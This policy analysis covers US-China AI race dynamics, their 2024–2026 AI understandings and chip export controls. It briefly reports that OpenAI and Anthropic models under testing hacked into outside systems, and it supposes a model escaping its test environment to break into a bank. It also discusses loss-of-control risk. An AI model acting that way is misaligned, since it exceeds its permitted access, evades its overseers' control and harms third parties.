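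Talk can also change how large the prize seems. If officials believe that the payoff from racing alone is 2.9 rather than 2, caution is better only while *p* is below about 9 percent. Saying that the winner of the AI race will rule the world could therefore be as dangerous as saying that China is racing. Sheehan thinks the dilemma is real but doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, because nuclear specialists find it hard to believe that AI could disable a country's nuclear forces. If he is right, the prize for racing alone is smaller and mutual caution is easier to sustain.

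Talk would also stop mattering if the danger were great enough. If mutual racing were worth −1 because it would probably end in catastrophe, caution would be better whatever the other country did. So a false belief can start a race only when racing is dangerous enough that neither country would race alone, but still better than being left behind. The example also leaves out repeated dealings, differences between the two countries and the possibility of a deal that each side can check, all of which could make caution easier.

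At least one person has reportedly tried to raise *p* on poor evidence. According to a New Yorker story that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

The Cold War is a clearer case. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" that supposedly favoured the Soviet Union, which had only about four intercontinental missiles ready to launch. The United States then built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually built more. Historians still disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one, since Moscow had its own reasons to want more missiles.

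### What formal models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Any safety a team gives up adds to its score, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in restating the model.

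The model represents rivalry as "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing to another team that builds AI safely. At 0, the team doesn't mind at all, and at 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance falls to 60 percent. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and still win, because the second team no longer cares enough about winning to take the risk.

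The model's more surprising result is that information can make disaster more likely. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is at its maximum, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the chance averages about 67 percent, mainly because two teams that know their capabilities are close will give up nearly all their safety to win.

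Governments may still have reason to inspect each other's AI programmes. The teams in the model learn about capabilities but can't make an agreement or punish anyone for breaking one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) looks at companies that can agree to slow down. It finds that the longer a company can hide its progress, the more tempting it is to break the agreement, because the company can build a larger lead before anyone responds. If governments behave similarly, information about a rival is more useful when there is a deal to enforce than when each side is just trying to win.

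*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which safe development is slower and costs more, while unsafe development risks a setback. When the final prize is close, developers who ignore safety tend to win. When it is far away, setbacks matter more, and under some conditions society benefits from extra risk-taking. In the basic version, the setback harms only the careless developer, so the model poorly describes losing control of a superintelligence. But the result suggests that persuading people that AGI is imminent could encourage racing even if their opinion of China stayed the same.

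Rendall and colleagues describe, without a formal model, two risks of a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose it, and it could start a war. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so each side might misjudge the balance of power. A government that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might attack the rival's data centres rather than wait, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The dispute over Taiwan, where TSMC makes many of the world's best chips, would become even more dangerous.

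Third, everyone could lose control of the AI, and Rendall and colleagues think a race would do the most harm here. They assume that unsafe AGI is quicker and easier to build than safe AGI. A race would then leave less time for safety research and reward developers who skipped it, and the least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone. This argument depends on superintelligence being possible fairly soon and on its goals being hard to control. Someone who doubts either will worry much less about losing control, but could still worry about war, since governments sometimes fight over threats that turn out to be imaginary.

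### Has American talk changed what China does?

The most direct evidence comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. According to Liu's article in Transformer, a Chinese participant at one gathering said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

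The remark is plausible, since American advocates of regulation face the same problem when opponents bring up China. But it is one unnamed person's comment, relayed by Sacks and then Liu. It concerns how hard it was to argue for safety in China, and doesn't show that the government decided to race or that any Chinese safety rule failed as a result.

China's public response at the time was different. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced an AI governance plan calling for "global solidarity". The AI+ Initiative came a month later and didn't mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan, with its cautious wording, came the next spring. Governments don't publish everything they intend, but if Trump's plan had pushed Beijing into a race to superintelligence, these documents would probably show some sign of it.

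Chinese safety advocates also kept speaking out. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warned about. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, though the *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown.

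Chinese labs have become more openly ambitious since the Action Plan, but there are other explanations. DeepSeek named AGI as its goal when it began in 2023, and in April of that year the Politburo told officials to pay attention to general AI. Both came soon after ChatGPT. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap after Anthropic said its Mythos model was edging closer to self-improvement. Something similar seems to have happened before China's 2017 plan. Two professors who had advised the government told the New York Times that year that a victory by Google's AlphaGo program over a champion Go player had deeply impressed Chinese politicians. These accounts are anecdotes too, but they suggest that American technology has influenced China more than American speeches have.

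To measure the effect of talk, a researcher would have to compare Chinese budgets, chip allocations and internal guidance before and after particular American statements, and separate the effect of those statements from that of new models and export controls that arrived at around the same time. Neither Liu nor Rendall and colleagues attempt this. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, does not seem to either. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that its contributors warn the race story could become self-fulfilling, but this is an argument about what could happen. Rendall and colleagues likewise say that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold, and cite a single magazine essay in support.

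The effect of race talk is easier to see in American policy, where politicians and companies invoke China to argue for fewer rules and more speed. If such arguments lead to looser rules and faster military use of AI, Chinese officials will see the results whether or not they pay attention to the speeches. This is probably the most likely way for American talk to start a race. But American AI companies also compete fiercely with one another, and they would probably spend much of the same money even if nobody in Washington mentioned China.

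## Why did Washington and Beijing reach AI understandings in 2024 and 2026?

Washington and Beijing reached AI understandings mainly because the promises required little of either government, needed no vote in Congress, and came when both governments wanted calmer relations. So the China-competition frame clearly doesn't block all cooperation on AI. It might still block more ambitious deals, but neither Biden nor Trump seems to have proposed one to Xi Jinping, which makes that possibility much harder to test.

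None of the five main meetings produced anything legally binding or limited what either country may build. Most of what the public knows about them comes from readouts, each government's own accounts of the meetings.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Form | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond holding the talks | Separate statements afterwards | Any shared commitment |
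| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment in both readouts | Verification, and what counts as human control |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start government talks on AI | Political commitment, announced in interviews and a ministry statement | An agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Political commitment in separate statements | What counts as an incident, and any duty to report one |
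| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI | Spoken understanding | A published text, and what counts as "major" |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Biden's officials believed that neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic damage, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They aimed for "competitive coexistence", in which America would keep its technological advantages and avoid a war. This goal allowed for talks about AI risk, but it also justified export controls on chips, which hindered the talks.

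American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted American export controls lifted. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and China's foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions.

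Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the Geneva exchanges more favorably, as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But neither side announced a result. The competition frame was partly responsible, since the chip controls were a more urgent topic for Chinese diplomats than AI safety. China's choice of delegates suggests that it also took the extreme risks less seriously at the time.

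Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear commitment in their readouts of the meeting.

The promise required no change from the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already required a human in such decisions. It was more of a step for China, which American officials had publicly urged to make such a commitment that May. But the statement left a large gap because it did not cover AI that advises the person who decides. If an AI system wrongly warned a president of incoming missiles, and the president had ten minutes to respond, the statement would still be satisfied because a human would be making the decision.

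After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the second round of the Geneva dialogue never reached the agenda, according to the Fudan researchers. The official talks remained stalled for more than a year.

### The restart in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The official record of the summit barely mentioned AI. Neither government's readout explicitly mentioned technology issues, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) opened with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability".

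The AI agreement came out in remarks around the summit. Trump told reporters on the way home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI.

The two sides described its purpose differently. Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, but also of putting "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and then spreading them to the world. The Chinese ministry spoke of the two countries developing and governing AI together for everyone's benefit. Protecting banks from hackers would fit both descriptions, but writing American values into global rules would fit only Bessent's.

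As the summit began, Singer thought useful talks were much more likely than in 2024. New American models such as Claude Mythos had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon do the same. Chinese researchers had also begun working on the risks the Americans had wanted to discuss in Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for extreme dangers, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

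Singer proposed starting with how to test models, for instance how to organise "red teams", groups of people who try to make a model misbehave before its release. Under his proposal, neither country would reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from models or the specialised biology knowledge it feeds into them. This is a good place to start because each side could learn something without giving the other a better model.

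### China's conditions, and a proposal to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were still developing or testing had hacked into outside systems. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means controlling how quickly AI takes over the work of building better AI. The letter did not specify how to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

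Around the beginning of September, China's state broadcaster, China Central Television, published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the next talks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, quotes the post in translation. The broadcaster called on Washington to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also insisted that the United States prove any rules would bind its own companies equally, and asked whether Washington should not first investigate those companies and subject them to outside audits.

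Both demands are reasonable for a government that suspects "AI safety" is another name for holding China back. But Beijing could also use the distinction between security and competition to reject any unwelcome proposal by calling it competition.

The think tank argues that Washington had already mostly met the demand about American companies. Its best evidence is that the Trump administration had used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, but did not restrict Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its other evidence is weaker. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, but it was unclear whether the federal government was, and the administration kept its framework for reviewing models secret. An Illinois law requires independent audits, but only from January 2028.

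The report urged American officials to ask China directly whether it would consider slowing frontier development. It did not expect a treaty, and proposed five smaller results:

- an emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns
- a narrow definition of the threats that would justify slowing down
- a regular working group on how to do it
- a declaration that research on keeping AI under control should be public
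- a joint statement by Trump and Xi about loss of control

The argument rests on self-interest rather than trust. The think tank reasons that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that it probably thinks the greatest danger of an uncontrollable AI comes from a hurried American company. This is speculation, though Xi had publicly called that summer for AI to stay "always under human control". It also only partly supports a mutual slowdown, because a party that feared American labs but trusted its own would want America to slow down and would see much less need to do so itself.

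By the end of September, the two governments had agreed to an emergency channel and further talks, but not to slow anything down or define what would justify doing so. Before the talks began, Bessent had publicly ruled out a pause.

### The incident channel

Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during talks mostly about trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump then hosted Xi in Washington. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November. It also announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

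"Super intelligence" here is Trump's new name for AI in general, not for AI far more capable than people. He chose it because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matched the White House account on substance, describing the same dialogue and channel, but still called the technology AI.

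The channel's purpose is clear enough, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would tell the other. If an American model escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese bank, Washington might call to explain that this was an accident rather than an attack. It might also say nothing and hope that the bank never noticed, and no published term of the agreement would forbid that.

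A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. But at the September summit, the two sides also promised to improve military communication. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that they agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and managing crises between their armed forces.

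The two governments soon expressed different views of the dialogue's future. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed more talks with Washington but called for a central United Nations role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In October, Wang Yi, the foreign minister, went further and asked the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His request was close to what Kratsios had ruled out.

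Trump was unenthusiastic even about domestic AI rules. At the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as intending to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

### Shenzhen and military AI

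Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models, but after the summit he spoke about military AI. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he considered this one of the trip's major achievements.

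Those two phrases describe different promises. A rule about any military decision could forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while a rule about major actions might let thousands of drones pick their own targets once a human had ordered the attack. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. The broad promise would probably go beyond that policy, but the narrow one might not change it. Bessent probably meant the narrow one, because he said later in the interview that a human must be involved before any "major military operation".

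China's readout did not mention the military understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for better coordination against AI risks and for AI to remain "under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's description but much vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The Lima commitment covered only nuclear weapons, but it is more solid because both governments published it.

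Trump gave yet another account, telling NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He repeated that he opposed strong regulation.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters lists tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting. As of 5 December, the latest developments on AI were from Shenzhen.

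### Presidents acted alone

One explanation is that Biden, in Lima in 2024, and Trump, three times in 2026, made only political commitments and so avoided Congress. In a treaty debate, any senator could have asked why America was trusting China.

This explains how the deals survived, but not why presidents wanted them or why they happened when they did. Trump had the same power in 2025, when the official AI dialogue was stalled. The explanation also doesn't show that Congress would have objected. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons might well have passed if Biden had sought approval.

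A president could test whether avoiding Congress mattered by asking it for something small, such as money to staff the incident channel. If both parties agreed, the frame would be less of an obstacle than it seems, and presidents would have been avoiding votes they could have won. If members refused because the money would help China, that would be good evidence that avoiding Congress had mattered.

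### The frame kept the deals small

The frame might instead have kept the deals small. Trump himself tied his reluctance about guardrails to keeping America ahead. After Shenzhen, Bessent insisted that the military promise had nothing to do with competition, which suggests he saw a need to keep the two apart. Washington and Beijing have also kept the hardest subjects out of their trade negotiations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the trade board they created in May seems to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room".

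But other causes could have produced equally small deals. Trump's administration dislikes AI regulation whoever proposes it, and Stan reports that it has asked the G20, which includes many American allies, not to govern AI. When Kratsios objected to "a globalist scheme of control", he was criticizing international institutions rather than China. Beijing has not offered to limit its own AI either. First agreements between rivals are also often modest. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow limited no weapons, although both governments had just come close to nuclear war.

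Comparing America's AI deals with China to its deals with allies would help separate the effect of rivalry from that of Trump's dislike of regulation. If he signed binding safety rules with Britain or Japan but refused the same rules with China, rivalry would be the likely reason. If he refused them with everyone, which seems closer to his record so far, his dislike of regulation would explain more. A serious Chinese offer of limits that America could verify would be a better test, since Washington would have to accept it or explain why not.

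### The incidents of summer 2026

The hacking incidents gave both governments a new reason to talk. American companies' models had broken into real systems, and a similar accident across a border could look like an attack. The Center for American Progress thinks the shock helped persuade leaders on both sides to engage. One would also expect governments to respond to such incidents by creating an incident channel.

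The dates limit how much the incidents can explain. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue in May, two months before the companies' disclosures in July, and the Lima statement came long before either. A more general fear of AI's capabilities may have helped to restart the talks, since Bessent was already alarmed in the spring by what he called a "step change" in the power of one model and by the risk of AI attacks on banks. The July incidents seem to have mainly influenced what officials discussed in September.

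Records of when American or Chinese officials first proposed the channel would help show whether the incidents led to it. If either side proposed it before July, the incidents at most sped it up. If the two sides met after a new incident during a serious trade dispute, when they would otherwise have little wish to meet, that would also suggest that incidents can prompt talks.

### The trade truce

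The wider truce best explains the timing. AI talks stopped during Trump and Xi's trade war in 2025 and resumed as it eased. The Stanford-hosted DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the May summit as another step in about six months of mutual de-escalation. Washington had eased some chip controls, and Beijing had suspended export controls on rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need.

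The same officials also handled both trade and AI. China's commerce ministry says the September AI talks were the first held within the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In the same week, Trump and Xi extended the trade truce by two months. Delegations that met to save the truce were unlikely to let a disagreement about AI ruin the summit.

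Still, the AI talks may be sturdier than this suggests. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, yet Xi still made the nuclear promise in Lima four months later. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the meeting went ahead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts worry the new rules, an unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics in Washington could still strain relations.

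The truce expires in January, which should provide the clearest test. If Trump and Xi let it lapse and the incident channel keeps working, the two governments must value the channel for its own sake. If China instead suspends the dialogue in protest, as it did with arms control talks in 2024, the AI understandings probably depended on trade. Extending the truce in Miami would be better for both countries but would not show whether the channel can survive without it.

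### Did Congress try to stop any of this?

Congress doesn't seem to have seriously tried to stop any of these steps, although a quiet effort would be hard to detect. Some senators, including Richard Blumenthal in May, doubted that talks with China would work, but that is much weaker opposition than legislating against them.

Some members of Congress, however, pushed for an agreement. In September, Representative Ted Lieu of California and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, both Democrats, urged Trump to get Xi to commit to human control of nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). They wrote that "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself". Xi had already affirmed something very similar with Biden, so they were asking Trump to get Xi to renew a promise.

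Any opponents in Congress had few chances to act, since none of the understandings needed a vote or offered China chips. Members could have tried to ban spending on the talks, as Congress did in 2011 with NASA's cooperation with China. But even a committed China hawk would find it hard to defend a vote against a hotline or against human control of nuclear weapons.

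## Do chip export controls help or hinder an agreement?

Chip export controls give Washington something to trade for an AI agreement. So far, Trump has eased them in return for money and calmer trade relations, but no president has done so for safety commitments. The controls also strengthen Beijing's suspicion that American talk of AI safety is a way of holding China back. The record since 2022 does not clearly show either effect, because official AI talks have moved forward both after Washington tightened the controls and after it loosened them.

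### How controls might help

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China won't accept a deal to slow AI that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", most obviously through chip controls, and to give up the threat in return for a deal that slows both countries.

Such a threat works only if Washington can carry it out, and controls that annoy Beijing without depriving it of much give Washington little leverage. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) call the present controls the worst of both worlds, because important technology still leaks to China while American firms lose some of their incentive to invest.

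Dario Amodei of Anthropic has a different reason for wanting controls. His September essay calling for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* explains how the two requests fit together. If AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too. For example, American labs with a one-year lead could spend six months on safety and still be six months ahead.

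That time is useful only if the companies spend it on safety. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, suggests that their fiercest competition comes from one another. A lead over DeepSeek would not stop OpenAI from overtaking Anthropic while Anthropic worked on safety. A country with a comfortable lead can also slow down without other countries' consent, so Amodei's argument supports safety work better than it supports an agreement. His argument is also in tension with Salib and Goldstein's argument, because lifting controls as part of a deal would shorten the lead.

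Controls might also make an agreement easier to police. If only a few Chinese companies could assemble enough chips to train a leading model, a deal would have to bind only those few. But controls also give companies a reason to hide chips. Chips split between smugglers' customers and rented servers in Malaysia would be far harder for inspectors to find than the same number in one large, licensed data centre in Shanghai.

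### Tracking chips for a treaty

If Washington and Beijing agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size, each would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were computing. The Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill now in the defence bill negotiations, could help establish the number and location. Rehman points to a clause that would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every advanced chip that American companies export. Those records could later give treaty inspectors a starting list. The clause permits the records but doesn't require them, and Rehman wants Congress to make them compulsory.

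The bill would also take effect slowly. Commerce would have two years to assess better mechanisms than the basic ones due in the first year, and up to two more years to require them if it chose to. If the bill became law this month, the better mechanisms might not be compulsory until about December 2030.

Checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a message works less well near China's border. A reply to a server in Hanoi within two milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away, which barely rules out the Chinese city of Nanning. If a slow network stretches the reply to three milliseconds, the limit grows to 450 kilometres and the chip could be in Nanning. The chip must also prove its identity, usually by signing the reply with a secret key stored inside it. Someone who extracted the key could answer from another machine.

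Even if the bill's location checks worked perfectly, they would cover the wrong chips for a treaty with China. The bill applies to exports, so it would leave out the chips in American data centres, which Beijing would most want to count. It would also miss Chinese chips, which made up more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. And a location check cannot show whether a chip is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

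China would have to trust the mechanism as well. The rules for H200 sales require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and the Fudan researchers say this has increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. A treaty would probably need a mechanism that is fitted to both countries' chips and that engineers from both countries could inspect. Engineers could still learn a lot from the American scheme about which methods work at scale.

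### How controls might get in the way

Chinese officials have some reason to connect AI safety with containment, because the same Americans often argue for both. Fudan's researchers noticed that on 14 May 2026, in the middle of the Beijing summit, Anthropic published a report urging tighter chip controls. That September, Amodei called for both an AI slowdown and a chip ban in an essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked it. An official in Beijing could reasonably have read the essay as a request for everyone to slow down and for China to slow down more.

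Beijing also gains from making this complaint, since it puts pressure on Washington to sell chips. But The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the controls, gives some history that supports the Chinese reading. Researchers first proposed restricting computing power to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. Around 2021 and 2022, American policymakers adapted the idea to slow down China. The essay concludes that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will keep doing so, because no worldwide rules can work without China. That forecast now looks too strong given the incident channel of September 2026, although the channel is far more limited than the regime the essay describes.

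Controls can also crowd out other subjects, as they seem to have done at Geneva in 2024. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes them as a main sticking point in trade negotiations in the summer of 2025. By the Beijing summit of May 2026, though, US trade representative Jamieson Greer was saying that chip controls were "not a major topic". Trump first told reporters that the subject hadn't come up, then said that it had. By then, Beijing was itself restricting purchases of the H200, so it had less reason to ask for chips at the summit.

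The most serious objection to export controls is that they push China to make its own chips, which would leave Washington with less to offer in negotiations and inspectors with fewer American chips to track. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that controls now only help Beijing become self-sufficient. But Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne.

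Rhodium's scenarios for 2030 compare America's computing power with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including chips rented abroad, and show how much depends on who is right. The looser policy would let Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest American cloud providers.

| US policy | American advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
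|---|---|---|
| Strict, well-enforced controls | 17 times | 5 times |
| Looser policy | 5 times | 3 times |

Strict controls look very effective if Chinese production would grow at the same pace under either policy. But if strict controls made it grow quickly instead of slowly, the American advantage would be fivefold, the same as under the looser policy with slow growth. The table can't settle the argument because nobody knows how strongly the controls affect Chinese production. It does suggest that MacCarthy overstates the case, since the American advantage is larger under strict controls in both columns.

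### Chips for safety

The most direct way to use the controls would be to sell China better chips in return for stronger safety commitments. Singer, who supports talks with Beijing, says the United States should reject any such "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He argues this only briefly, but his article suggests a reason. He wants talks in which both governments accept that extreme risks are real and that managing them serves their own interests. A government that believed this would not need chips as an incentive, and offering them might teach it to hold back safety work until the next offer. Thorbecke also writes that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips" and wants safety talks kept separate from economic competition.

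Another objection is that a delivered chip works for years, whereas a government can abandon a safety commitment in a day, perhaps without anyone noticing. Renting out computing power instead would solve part of this problem, because an American cloud company could cut off its Chinese customers if Beijing broke its commitment. But Beijing left H200s in a warehouse to avoid depending on America, so it is unlikely to welcome an arrangement that would make it more dependent.

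Several hawks attacked the December 2025 decision to allow H200 chip sales to China partly because Washington got so little in return. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) made this argument and added that China didn't even want the chips. FDD (2025), a hawkish think tank, warned that the sale would set a bad precedent for future negotiations. Someone who objects only to the terms could accept chip sales in exchange for limits on Chinese AI that America could verify. FDD would surely refuse even that deal, because it opposes any easing of the controls.

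Supporters of an exchange can answer that Washington already trades controls for other things, so perhaps the two governments could trade them for AI safety commitments too. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which Fortune (2025) said had turned the controls into "something like a bargaining chip". That October he suspended a rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing paused its new restrictions on rare earths. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls this a "freeze-for-freeze agreement".

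The minerals deal, however, was easier to check. An American manufacturer knows within weeks whether its rare earths have arrived, while a Chinese promise to test models properly might go unkept for years before anyone found out. An exchange would therefore make the most sense if China offered something visible, such as letting inspectors into a data centre.

Beijing also might not accept the chips on offer. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks, but they don't expect China to accept conditional approvals in place of fair market access. The H200 offer, which involves a payment to the US government and a detour for testing, is the kind of conditional approval they mean.

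### A ban in law or a rule the president can relax

Trump could relax most of the present controls himself. Even the November 2026 rule on rented chips leaves Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026). If Congress wrote a ban into law, the president could no longer offer that kind of concession, which would shrink the American win-set. He could still threaten tighter controls, because a ban sets only a minimum.

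The president's discretion over chip export controls can help or hurt AI-risk advocates. A president who can relax the controls in return for a safety agreement can also relax them for a share of Nvidia's revenue, as Trump did. A ban would prevent the president from trading relief for something less valuable than a safety agreement, but it would also prevent him from trading it for the agreement itself. Relief that depends on one president is also worth less to Beijing, because the next president could withdraw it.

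Congress could avoid some of this by writing a ban with a waiver. The 1974 trade law that tied Soviet tariffs to emigration let the president waive the condition if he reported that doing so would promote freer emigration. Moscow rejected the terms, but presidents used the waiver for Romania in 1975, Hungary in 1978 and China in 1980. A chip law could similarly let a president lift the ban after certifying that China had accepted limits on advanced AI that the United States could verify. Beijing would then know what it had to do to get the ban lifted, and trade concessions, such as a promise to buy soybeans, would not be enough.

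### The controls and the talks, date by date

If export controls strongly helped or hindered AI talks, the talks should tend to advance or stall after the US government changed the controls. The table lists the main changes and what followed each one.

| Date | Change in controls | What happened to AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tightened: first limits on advanced chips | None for 13 months |
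| October 2023 | Tightened: new thresholds catch the A800 | Both countries signed Britain's Bletchley Declaration on AI safety two weeks later; Biden and Xi agreed to start talks in November |
| December 2024 | Tightened: limits on fast memory and more chipmaking machines | Came two weeks after the Lima statement; no further talks |
| January 2025 | Tightened: AI Diffusion Rule | No second round |
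| April 2025 | Tightened: H20 sales halted | None |
| May 2025 | Loosened: Diffusion Rule dropped | None |
| July 2025 | Loosened: H20 sales allowed | None |
| September 2025 | Tightened: restrictions extended to subsidiaries | None |
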